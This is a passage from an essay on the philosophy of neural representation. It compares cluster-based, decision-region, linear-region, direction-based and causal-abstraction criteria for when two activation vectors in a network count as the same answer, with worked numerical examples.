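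Clusters in the final hidden layer are the least interesting ones for Shea to find, because they match the labels. A cat cluster there represents that the photograph shows a cat, which the output also represents. NETtalk is a better example because its hidden layer separated categories broader than individual phonemes.

The evidence for earlier layers is more limited. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites work that found a weaker form of collapse in intermediate layers, and *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports collapse before the last layer in networks trained to predict quantities instead of classes. But NC1 measures only how vectors cluster by the classes a researcher supplies, so it can't reveal a cluster for a category like "vowel" if those classes are just the output labels.

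Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked directly for unlabelled categories. They merged the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five new labels until its vectors appeared to have collapsed. They then ran a clustering algorithm on the vectors, and the clusters matched the original ten classes with 93 per cent accuracy on test images. Two smaller clusters can therefore exist within what looks like a single tight one, which is consistent with Shea's levels of description.

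Shea's argument from generalisation also requires new inputs to fall into the clusters formed by training inputs, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed collapse on training images but reported a "failure of test collapse" on new images from CIFAR-10.

Tighter clusters don't necessarily improve generalisation much either. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, one network's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images rose from 88.72 per cent when it first stopped making training errors to 89.44 per cent at the end of training. The median gain across all their combinations of network and dataset was about 0.35 percentage points, and some networks got slightly worse. The link may be stronger in grokking, where a network begins to do well on new inputs long after it has fitted its training examples. *Explaining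 Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* ties this delay to the emergence of collapse.

Papyan and colleagues also found that, as training went on, the networks came to give almost every new image the label of the nearest class mean. A new vector can therefore get the right label while lying well outside the cluster that the training examples formed, provided it is nearer to that cluster's mean than to any other. This weakens Shea's argument, because a network can then generalise without its new vectors falling inside the old clusters. One could widen the clusters to include them, but the training vectors don't determine by how much.

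Shea's later description, from 2021, fits these results better. In it, a trained network maps regions of input space to regions of output space. Several input regions can map to the same output, and knowing the right output for one region does not, to a first approximation, help work out the right output for another. A region, unlike a set of recorded vectors, needs a boundary. That boundary could follow either the spread of the actual vectors or the line where the label changes.

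## Should the boundary follow the data or the label?

A boundary drawn where the label changes can be calculated exactly because it depends only on the weights and the readout, whereas one drawn around recorded vectors depends on which inputs were run through the network. Azhar (2014) follows the label in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, proposing that the vehicles of content in a hidden layer are the regions of its state space that lead to a given output. These regions are polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, though Azhar's can extend to infinity. In *Intersecting regions*, Wiles and Ollila (1992) had already credited Jeffrey Elman with matching each region of a hidden layer's space to a class of equivalent outputs.

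### A boundary from the weights

Azhar's simplest case, as Townsend describes it, is a network with two hidden units and one output unit that sorts inputs into two classes. If the hidden units have activation levels h1 and h2, the output is

y = tanh(2·h1 + 3·h2 + 0.3)

The weights are 2 and 3, and the constant 0.3 is called the bias. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. Suppose that an output above 0 means class 1 and an output below 0 means class 2. (Townsend's prose assigns the classes this way and the accompanying inequalities do the reverse, but swapping the names doesn't move the boundary.) Since tanh is zero only at zero, the boundary is the line

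2·h1 + 3·h2 + 0.3 = 0, or h2 = −(2/3)·h1 − 0.1

The vector (0.8, 0.2) gives 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.5 inside the brackets, so it belongs to class 1. The vector (−0.5, −0.6) gives −2.5, so it belongs to class 2.

Each extra output unit adds a line that cuts the plane into smaller regions. Three output units that can each be on or off have eight possible combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so a hidden layer of two units can't produce all eight.

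Cowan and Gibson (1990), in *On the decision regions of multilayer perceptrons*, note that even networks of an early two-layer design can form disconnected decision regions, so if a region is a vehicle, a vehicle can consist of separate pieces.

Azhar also allows two thresholds with a gap between them, where the network gives neither answer. For example, class 1 might require an output above 0.5 and class 2 an output below −0.5. Since tanh(0.549) is about 0.5, the gap contains every vector for which 2·h1 + 3·h2 + 0.3 lies between −0.549 and 0.549. This is a strip about 0.30 wide along the old boundary. If both hidden units range from −1 to 1, it covers about 18 per cent of the state space. Borderline vectors such as (0.1, −0.1), with an output of 0.20, now get no label. But a vector unlike anything in the training data can still lie well outside the strip and get one.

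### Content from mutual information

The weights determine the regions but not what they represent. For that, Azhar uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable tells us about another. If X is the class of an input and Y is the region its hidden vector falls in, their mutual information in bits is

I(X;Y) = Σ_x Σ_y p(x, y) · log2 [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the proportion of inputs that belong to class x and land in region y, and p(x) and p(y) are the overall proportions for the class and the region. If class and region were unrelated, every fraction in the formula would equal 1, so every logarithm and the total would be 0. Each pair of class and region contributes one term to the sum, and a region's content is the class with the largest term for that region.

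Azhar's example has ten inputs, five in each class. One input from class 2 lands in the region for class 1, so region 1 holds six vectors and region 2 holds four.

| Region | From class 1 | From class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.3) = 0.368 | 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.3) = −0.158 |
| Region 2 | 0 | 0.4 × log2(0.4/0.2) = 0.400 |

The total is 0.610 bits, compared with 1 bit for a network that sorts all ten correctly. Region 1 has the content "class 1" and region 2 has the content "class 2". The stray input counts as misrepresented because it belongs to class 2 but its vector lies in region 1. Shea's method discards misclassified inputs before looking for clusters, whereas Azhar's keeps them and still gives each region a single content.

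A region's content depends on how common each class is. Suppose a network labels 10 cats and 20 dogs "cat" and 10 cars "car". All the cats and dogs land in the "cat" region, so the region is equally closely tied to both classes. But cats contribute 0.25 × log2(1/0.75) = 0.104 and dogs contribute 0.5 × log2(1/0.75) = 0.208. By Azhar's rule, the region that produces the label "cat" therefore has the content "dog". With 20 cats and 10 dogs, it would have the content "cat". So on Azhar's account, the data determine what the region represents, even though they don't move its boundary.

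### Where clusters and regions disagree

The two criteria often agree. As Townsend points out, Shea's clusters contain only correctly classified vectors, so a cluster for one class should lie inside the region for that class. But one region can contain several clusters, as in the network that Yang and colleagues trained on merged classes. Two vectors from different clusters in the same region are then the same answer by label but different vehicles by cluster.

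A boundary between labels can also cut through a cluster. For example, a network may label blue and purple colour samples correctly even though their output vectors are close together. Grouping by distance alone would put these vectors in the same cluster. Shea's refinement splits a cluster where the next layer's response changes sharply, so it would separate them if the response changes sharply enough at the boundary. In that case, the next layer's response determines the grouping, despite the short distance between the vectors.

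The criteria differ most for vectors far from all the data. Suppose the inputs in Azhar's network form two tight clusters, one centred on (0.8, 0.2) in region 1 and one on (−0.5, −0.6) in region 2. The vector (−0.9, 0.95) belongs to neither cluster, but its output is 0.87, so it gets the label "class 1" even with the stricter threshold of 0.5. Yet it is closer to the centre of the class 2 cluster, at a distance of 1.60, than to the centre of the class 1 cluster, at 1.86.

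Townsend notes that even in Azhar's examples the actual vectors may fill only a small part of their region, but the network may still be able to produce vectors in the rest. When Townsend gave a colour network with two hidden units up to 100,000 random inputs, the resulting vectors spread across the whole state space, though most densely near its edges. The network assigned a label to every input, even though many may not correspond to any real colour.

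### Confidence far from the data

In a large class of networks, the softmax values show high confidence for vectors far from the data, so they don't reveal that distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the standard choice today.

Such a network divides its input space into finitely many polytopes called linear regions. Within each one, the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the constants a are fixed. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logits are α(Vx) + a. As α grows, the constants become negligible and the gaps between the logits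 widen in proportion to α, so the highest softmax value approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two rows of V are identical in any linear region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect ordinary trained networks to meet.

For example, suppose that in the last region the cat, dog and car logits are 0.3α, 0.1α and 0. The softmax value for "cat" is 0.84 when α is 10, 0.98 when α is 20, and above 0.9999 when α is 50.

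The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. It applies more naturally to a hidden layer of ReLUs, because the layer's activations have no maximum and the layers after it form a ReLU network themselves.

Common corrections don't solve the problem. Dividing all the logits by a constant before softmax lowers the confidence, but a larger α raises it again. Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold doesn't help, because a large enough α pushes the confidence above any threshold less than 1. For the same reason, Azhar's gap between two thresholds wouldn't catch these vectors.

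A radial basis function network can avoid this problem. Each of its scores is a weighted sum of terms that shrink as the input moves away from the training examples. When the input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero, so the softmax values become nearly equal, at about a third each for three classes. With a suitable cutoff, the network gives no answer for these inputs.

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues trained ReLU networks on batches that were half noise images and penalised any confident output on the noise. A stronger version searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point of highest confidence and penalised the network there. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and also lowered it on images from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

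Later remedies measure how unusual a vector is, but each can miss some unusual vectors. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) derives a score for a network's last layer. The score indicates low risk when a vector lies in the directions in which the training data vary most, or when the vector is far from the decision boundary. A vector far from both the data and the boundary could therefore still be rated low risk. *TRUST* (2025) assumes that training data form many small, separate clusters and judges uncertainty by the angle between a new vector and the nearest cluster. Stretching a vector doesn't change its angle, so this measure can't distinguish a typical cat vector from the same vector made ten times as long.

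### The same answer or none?

Suppose the wildlife camera records a frame of pure static, and the hidden vector is far out in the "cat" region. On Shea's account, the vector lies outside every cluster, so it isn't a vehicle and the hidden layer represents nothing. On Azhar's account, the vector has the same content as every other vector in the region, so the hidden layer misrepresents static as a cat.

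Azhar's verdict fits what happens next. The camera keeps the frame because the later layers gave this vector the same label as a cat's, and anyone reviewing the footage would call that a mistake. But the region got its content from inputs that fill only a small part of it, which is weak support for extending that content to the rest. The content also depends on how many static frames land in the region. If they outnumbered cats two to one, as the dogs did above, the region would represent static by Azhar's rule, and the camera's hidden layer would be right.

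It is best to judge whether the vector gives the same answer or none from the whole readout, including any detector that blocks the label when a vector is too far from the training data. With such a detector, the "cat" region stops near the data, and everything beyond it belongs to a "none" region. If there is no detector, the output is still "cat", even though it is wrong. The boundary should therefore follow the label, and it follows the data only where some part of the system responds to distance from the data.

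### Linear regions

The linear regions in Hein and colleagues' proof divide the vectors differently than the decision regions do. Two vectors are in the same linear region if they switch the same later units on and off, so the network applies the same formula, Vx + a, to both. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using linear regions to describe what networks have learned. They label each region with a spline code, a string with a 1 for each later unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

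A toy network shows how the partitions differ. It has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units with outputs max(0, x) and max(0, y). The cat score is the sum of these outputs, and the dog score is always 1. The linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane, because each unit switches on where its input becomes positive.

| Input (x, y) | Spline code | Cat score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 11 | 3 | cat |
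| (0.2, 0.1) | 11 | 0.3 | dog |
| (−1, 2) | 01 | 2 | cat |

Dividing the inputs by linear region and dividing them by label give different partitions, and neither is a finer version of the other. The top two inputs share a linear region but get different labels, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) get the same label but lie in different linear regions.

Single linear regions are far too small to serve as answers in a real network. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, and InceptionV1, an image classifier that Black and colleagues studied, has a layer with a 40,768-dimensional state space. The essay *On polytopes* argues that listing all the regions is hopeless. It criticises a paper for advertising a method whose running time is proportional to the number of regions, because there are too many regions for such a method to be practical.

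Black and colleagues avoid this by grouping regions whose spline codes differ in only a few digits. Neighbouring regions differ by one unit switching on or off, so the network usually treats them similarly. But someone still has to choose how many digits may differ, so the cutoff problem remains in the space of spline codes.

They tested three predictions, using InceptionV1 and language models of the GPT-2 family:

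- **Small regions should each have one meaning.** Most clusters of activation vectors did, and spline codes, which record only which units are on, also formed meaningful groups. One group held the web prefixes "http" and "https", and another held words for patients in medical trials. This supports the idea that nearby vectors have similar meanings, which Shea would also expect.
- **Boundaries between linear regions should be denser between images of different classes.** To measure density, they counted the differing digits in two spline codes and divided by the distance between the vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically clear, it grew towards the output, and it did not appear in an untrained network.
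- **When a vector is stretched, its label should change where boundaries are dense.** This mostly failed. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the origin and the original vector, yet the label often changed much further out, where boundaries were sparse.

The toy network shows how that failure is possible. Stretching (0.2, 0.1) to (2, 1) changes the label from "dog" to "cat" without crossing any boundary between linear regions.

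### Directions

Many researchers who study the inside of networks hold instead that a vector's direction in state space determines what it represents, and its length determines how strongly. A vector can also combine several directions, so one for "cat" and one for "outdoors" can add up to a cat outdoors. Twenty independent yes-or-no features therefore need only twenty directions, whereas giving each combination its own region would take 1,048,576 regions. Black and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't yet break a network's representations into features that can be understood independently.

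In Azhar's network, stretching a vector can change its label, so two vectors with the same direction can be different answers. For the vector (−0.04, −0.04), the expression 2·h1 + 3·h2 + 0.3 equals 0.1, and the label is "class 1". Stretching the vector tenfold, to (−0.4, −0.4), lowers the value to −1.7 and changes the label to "class 2". The bias of 0.3 causes the change. Without it, the boundary would pass through the origin and stretching would not change the label. Larger networks behave similarly. When Black and colleagues stretched InceptionV1's hidden vector for a photograph of a cougar, the label changed to "cheetah". Someone who thinks direction determines the answer can reply that the label changed only to a similar animal, and that no training image had produced a vector of that length.

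Networks may also need to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. Their directions then can't all be at right angles, so activity along one spills over into others, an arrangement called superposition. ReLUs can suppress this interference. In an example from Black and colleagues, one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, while another responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose a later unit adds the two outputs and subtracts 1.5. If both units are active at level 1, the total is 0.5 and the later unit switches on, but if only one is active, the total is −0.5 and it stays off. The later unit therefore responds only to car wheels, the one thing both units detect.

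Explaining this example requires both accounts, because the inputs lie along directions but a threshold determines which combination matters. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) goes further, constructing a layer that computes whether each pair of features is present together, using far fewer hidden units than there are pairs. For example, 100 features form 4,950 pairs. A network can thus use thresholds heavily in its computations while its features remain directions.

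Black and colleagues' own results also partly support directions. They extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT2-small, a small language model, and found that the directions largely had single meanings, even though they crossed many linear regions.

The work of 2025 and 2026 doesn't clearly favour either side. Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, forced the layers of a network into a polytope-based structure and lost little performance. This is evidence that a network can work well with such a structure, but not that ordinary training produces one. *TRUST* compares vectors by angle, which suits the directions view, but it measures the angles from clusters. The 2026 experiments on neural collapse can't distinguish between the accounts either, because at full collapse the class means also lie in different directions when measured from the overall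 average. Sorting the training vectors by direction therefore gives the same groups as sorting them by cluster or label.

There may also be no single right answer. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* treats the choice between units and directions as a question about vehicles, and Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that language models contain several kinds of vehicle. If so, directions could carry separate features in the middle of a classifier while decision regions determine its final answer. To find out which of them later layers respond to, researchers have to change a layer's vectors and see what happens to the output.

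## Can causal tests show which vectors are the same answer?

Researchers can change a network's activation vectors directly, which suggests a test of sameness that doesn't rely on distance. Two vectors are the same answer if replacing one with the other changes nothing that a chosen higher-level description includes. In the opening example, replacing the logit vector A (4, 1, 0) with B (2, 1.8, 0) keeps the label "cat" but lowers the softmax value for "cat" from 0.94 to 0.51. A and B are therefore the same answer if the description includes only labels, but not if it also includes that softmax value.

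For whole layers, this test is equivalent to comparing decision regions. In a feedforward network, a layer's vector determines everything that comes after it, so two vectors pass the test for labels exactly when they lie in the same region. Swapping only part of a layer tests something more, because the result then also depends on the units that were not swapped. Two partial vectors are the same answer only if swapping one for the other never changes the result, whatever values the other units have.

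### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the test precise by describing both the network and the simpler account of it as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of its causes. In a network, each unit is a variable. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value.

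An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. One runs the network on a source input, copies the values of some hidden units, and pastes them into a run on a base input. Engineers often call this activation patching.

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed model L and a simpler model H. It holds when the simpler model ignores distinctions in the detailed one but still predicts the results of interventions:

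τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simpler model. Run gives the resulting values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the simpler model's. The two sides must be equal for every permitted intervention.

In the basic case, constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of units, and some units may belong to no group. A map turns each group's vectors into values of that group's variable. Vectors that the map sends to the same value count as the same answer.

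### A network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

The high-level model has three variables. M1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it differs, and M2 does the same for the second pair. R, the final answer, is 1 ("yes") if M1 and M2 are equal.

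The network receives four numbers, x1 to x4, each either 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has two units for each pair:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

If x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, (h1, h2) is (1, 0). If x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, it is (0, 1). If x1 and x2 match, it is (0, 0). The sum d1 = h1 + h2 is therefore the size of the difference in the first pair. Similarly, d2 = h3 + h4 is the size of the difference in the second pair.

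The second hidden layer has four units, with the values max(0, d1 − d2), max(0, d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output unit adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, which gives

y = max(0, |d1 − d2| − 0.99 × (d1 + d2))

The readout is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is above 0. (The paper's text lists the last two output weights as +0.99, but only −0.99 gives the stated result. With +0.99, two differing pairs would produce an output of 1.98 and the wrong answer. The larger network on which this one is based, in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), *Causal Abstraction*, subtracts at this step.)

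| First pair (h1, h2) | Second pair (h3, h4) | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.01 | no |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | yes |

The base input (0, 0, 1, 0) has a matching first pair and a differing second pair, so the answer is "no". If we run the source input (1, 0, 0, 0) and paste its first-pair state, (1, 0), into the base run, both differences become 1, so y falls to 0 and the answer changes to "yes". Setting M1 to 0 in the high-level model has the same effect. Pasting in (0, 1) from another source also gives the same result.

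The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are therefore the same answer to "does the first pair match?". But they are about 1.41 apart, while each is 1 away from (0, 0), which is the opposite answer. As with the three vectors in the opening example, no distance cutoff groups these states correctly.

Distance is misleading here because h1 and h2 have the same connection weights to the next layer, which therefore depends only on their sum. This weakens Shea's case for clusters, which relied on nearby states being guaranteed similar treatment whatever the weights are. Once the weights are fixed, even distant states can be guaranteed identical treatment. In the 2003 thesis, Shea requires states with the same content in one thinker to be physically similar, and requires the way of sorting states to match the mechanism's causal processes. If physical similarity means nearness in state space, this network can't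 meet both requirements.

*Causal Abstraction* reports a complete check of the larger network, which compares three shapes instead of two numbers. The network has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. The network and the high-level model agree on all of them.

These tests cover only states that some input produces. No input gives (1, 1) for the first pair, because x1 can't be both larger and smaller than x2. Geiger and colleagues' map counts a pair as matching whenever its two units are equal, so it would count (1, 1) as matching. But if an engineer set the units to (1, 1) by hand while the second pair matched, d1 would be 2 and y would be 0.02, so the answer would be "no", as if the first pair differed. The abstraction still holds for interchange interventions, but it doesn't establish the meaning of vectors that those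 interventions can't produce.

### The same network with other numbers

Geiger and colleagues use only 0 and 1 as inputs, but the weights work with any real numbers. Extending their example in this way, which they don't do themselves, gives results like these:

| d1 | d2 | y | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 0 | 5 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | yes | yes |
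| 1 | 200 | 0.01 | no | yes |

The outputs 0.01 and 0.05 count as the same answer because the readout depends only on whether y is above 0. Differences of 1 and 200 also give 0.01, but in that case the answer "no" is wrong because both pairs differ. When d2 is the larger difference, the total before the final max is 0.01 × d2 − 1.99 × d1. The network therefore gives the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

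The extension also changes which hidden states count as the same answer. The states (1, 0) and (200, 0) both occur when the first pair differs, but they fail the test because, when the second pair has a difference of 1, (1, 0) leads to "yes" and (200, 0) leads to "no". If the inputs can be any real numbers, no two sizes of difference count as the same answer. For example, differences of 1 and 2 lead to different outputs when the other difference is 300, which is more than 199 times 1 but only 150 times 2.

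Suppose instead that every difference above zero lies between 1 and 100. Then no difference can be more than 100 times another, so all of them count as the same answer again. The weights haven't changed, so the result of the test depends on which inputs we allow.

Researchers usually report a score instead of requiring perfect agreement. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. This score may be high even when two supposedly equivalent states have different effects for a few combinations of inputs.

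Even calling the "no" for 1 and 200 an error depends on which high-level model we choose. A model with an exception for differences more than 199 times apart would fit the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues accept that an intermediate state can misrepresent only if we sometimes prefer a simpler model to one that fits better. They suggest we might prefer the simpler model because it predicts more, or because a larger system corrects departures from it.

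### One device, two gates

Several groupings of the same states can also pass the causal test. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) describes a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can have a low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) or high (7–10) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

If low and middle count as 0 and high counts as 1, the device is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If only low counts as 0, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. So low and middle are the same answer under the AND grouping but not under the OR grouping. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation.

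This problem is milder than the one Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised when they argued that almost every physical system implements every computation. Their arguments allow arbitrary mappings, in which quite different physical states stand for the same computational state. But Shagrir's groupings use ordinary voltage ranges and apply them consistently to inputs and outputs.

The test does rule out the grouping in which middle counts as 1 and low and high both count as 0. Two low inputs give a low output, which counts as 0. Replacing one of them with a high input should make no difference, since both count as 0, but the output becomes middle, which counts as 1. The AND grouping, the OR grouping and the full description with three levels remain.

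*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* separates how we group physical states from how we interpret the groups. For example, if we keep the low and middle voltages together but assign 1 to that group and 0 to the high group, the AND gate becomes an OR gate. No voltage has changed groups, so indeterminacy about interpretation doesn't affect which states are the same answer.

Shagrir argues that what the device's voltages represent must determine how they are grouped, and therefore which gate the device is, because the device behaves identically under either grouping. Shagrir grants that changing what the voltages represent often makes no difference. A calculator would perform the same computation if its 0 and 1 stood for apples and oranges. But the change matters when it alters which voltages are grouped together.

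One objection is that circuits respond to voltages, not to meanings. Shagrir agrees, but replies that what drives a process differs from what makes it a process of a certain type. Anyone who wants to assign contents to types of vehicle faces a harder problem, because the types would now depend on the contents.

The philosopher Frances Egan denies that anything is left for content to determine. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir challenges her to explain such cases without giving up realism about computation. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that nothing about the device's computation is indeterminate once we have specified how it behaves at different voltages. This is a good reason to accept the three-level description, which contains all the facts about the device. But a user who needs a yes or a no still can't tell from that description whether middle is the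 same answer as low.

Other critics consider the wider mechanism around the device. Suppose that two motion sensors feed the device, and that its output controls a wildlife camera that records only when the output is high. Low and middle outputs are then equivalent, because the camera records on neither. The causal test can now be applied to the inputs too. Swapping a low input for a middle one never affects whether the camera records, so low and middle inputs are the same answer. Swapping middle for high does affect it when the other input is high. The device is an AND gate in this camera. If the camera instead recorded at any output except low, the device would be an OR gate by the same reasoning. The causal test therefore can't determine which readout to use, but given one, it can determine which earlier states are the same answer.

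We can also group outputs by the device's intended task. Suppose the designer wanted the camera to record whenever either sensor gave a middle or high voltage, but accidentally set it to record only at high. The device was meant to be an OR gate, but its mechanism makes it an AND gate. The mechanism better indicates which answers the device actually gives, and some of those answers are wrong because they don't fit the task. If nothing is connected to the output, however, only the intended task could give us a reason to prefer one grouping over the other.

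Williams and colleagues would not expect one grouping to be correct for every purpose. They reject the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition, and judge each one by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

### Re-describing a layer

In the pair-comparing network, each high-level variable has its own units, but training usually spreads several variables over the same units. Researchers therefore often use a reversible function to convert a layer's activation levels into new coordinates before testing it. Geiger and colleagues call this a translation. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under some admissible translation.

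The simplest translations are rotations. In the pair-comparing network, one can rotate the axes for h1 and h2 by 45 degrees to get the coordinates

(h1 + h2)/√2 and (h2 − h1)/√2

The rotation moves the state (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71) and (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71), and leaves (0, 0) where it was. The first two states now differ only in the second coordinate, which doesn't affect later layers. Both differ from (0, 0) in the first coordinate, which does.

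In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the same task and searched for suitable rotations. Swaps for the two pair relations had the predicted effect 99 per cent of the time in the first hidden layer, 67 per cent in the second and 53 per cent in the third. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. A rival algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored between 49 and 55 per cent in every layer. These results suggest that the network computes the two relations early and that a rotation can no longer separate them near the output.

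More complicated translations can make it look as if the researcher invented the implementation. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four inputs, whose first gate computes whether the first pair matches. The second gate computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies the second gate. Nothing depends on the first gate, so swapping its value never changes the output.

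No gate computes whether the second pair matches, but one can infer it from the two gates, because the pair matches exactly when their values are equal. With this translation, the circuit counts as an implementation of the three-variable algorithm. However, setting M1 to 0 now requires replacing the second gate with one that ignores the first pair and outputs 1 when the second pair differs, rather than making a simple swap. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that the original circuit worked by comparing two relations.

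### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the causal test becomes trivial if any reversible translation is admissible. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different vectors.
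- Every layer has vectors that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if each input has its own vector, a complex enough translation can identify the input and assign the values the algorithm would have at that step. If every output is reachable, the translation can also convert swapped values back into a vector that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, because the translation requires perfect information about both the hidden states and the network. Almost any grouping of vectors could pass such a test, even one unrelated to how the network works.

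The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built network because the network breaks the second assumption. Its first hidden layer gives (0, 0) for every matching first pair, so nobody could recover x1 from that layer. For an algorithm that stores x1, (0, 0) would have to mean both "x1 is 0" and "x1 is 1". *Causal Abstraction* points out that abstraction fails when one hidden state must have two meanings. Complete neural collapse would also break the assumption, since all training images in a class would share one vector in the final hidden layer.

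Sutter and colleagues also showed that many of these translations can be learned in practice. They repeated the same-relation experiment using reversible neural networks as translations. The decline in the third layer disappeared, and the scores for the two-relation algorithm were nearly perfect in every layer. The earlier evidence about where the network computes the relations therefore depends on allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. With the most complex translation, even an untrained network scored over 80 per cent.

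They then tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduced two people, one of whom gave or said something to the other, and the model had to predict the recipient's name. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear translations could match the algorithm to models of every size. The match was nearly perfect even before the models were trained. The untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem doesn't apply.

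Linear translations may miss information that a network uses, while unrestricted ones can find algorithms that the network doesn't use. As an example of the first risk, Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, though they know of no causal variable stored that way in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues found that scores from linear translations followed a model's actual ability more closely than scores from non-linear ones. This inclined them towards the linear view, though they say they can't justify the intuition formally. They recommend linear translations when there is independent reason to expect linear coding, and otherwise a trade-off between a translation's complexity and its accuracy.

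### Testing a grouping on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept unrestricted translations as enough for a minimal notion of implementation, because each one gives a researcher control over the network, at least in principle. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also help predict what happens with new inputs or after further training, which requires a translation that fits how the network works.

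Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child is really comparing relations, they should also be able to do this with pairs of arrows pointing up or down. If they can't, the internal state that seemed to mean "same" meant, at best, "same" for a limited range of objects.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this standard. The learned translation had low accuracy on test sentences with names absent from the data used to learn it, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would handle altered tasks. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

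Geiger and colleagues are also reassured that the trivial translations are hard to learn, and say that even reversible networks with many layers failed to learn them. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, whose score stayed near 50 per cent in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, but not of the algorithm that compares relations or the one for names. Difficulty alone therefore won't exclude bad translations.

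Generalisation is a better filter, but a translation can generalise to some new inputs and not others. Sutter and colleagues' translations worked on new test examples when the names were familiar. A researcher who cared only about those names would have no reason to reject the translations on this ground, even for an untrained model. Researchers therefore have to specify the range of new inputs on which a grouping must hold before they use a translation to decide which vectors are the same answer.

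## Do differences inside a region carry content?

Two vectors can count as the same answer and still differ. In the opening example, the highest-score readout labels both A and B "cat", although the softmax value for "cat" is 0.94 in A and 0.51 in B. The difference may be noise, like the difference between two people's handwriting of "cat". A and B may have the same content but differ in confidence. Or their contents may differ, for example because they represent different probabilities.

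A fourth vector helps separate these readings. D has logits of (2, 0, 1.8) for cat, dog and car, and softmax values of (0.51, 0.07, 0.42). B and D have the same label and the same value for "cat", but the runner-up is "dog" in B and "car" in D. If vectors in the "cat" region could differ only in confidence that the photograph shows a cat, B and D would be identical.

### Classification as discarding information

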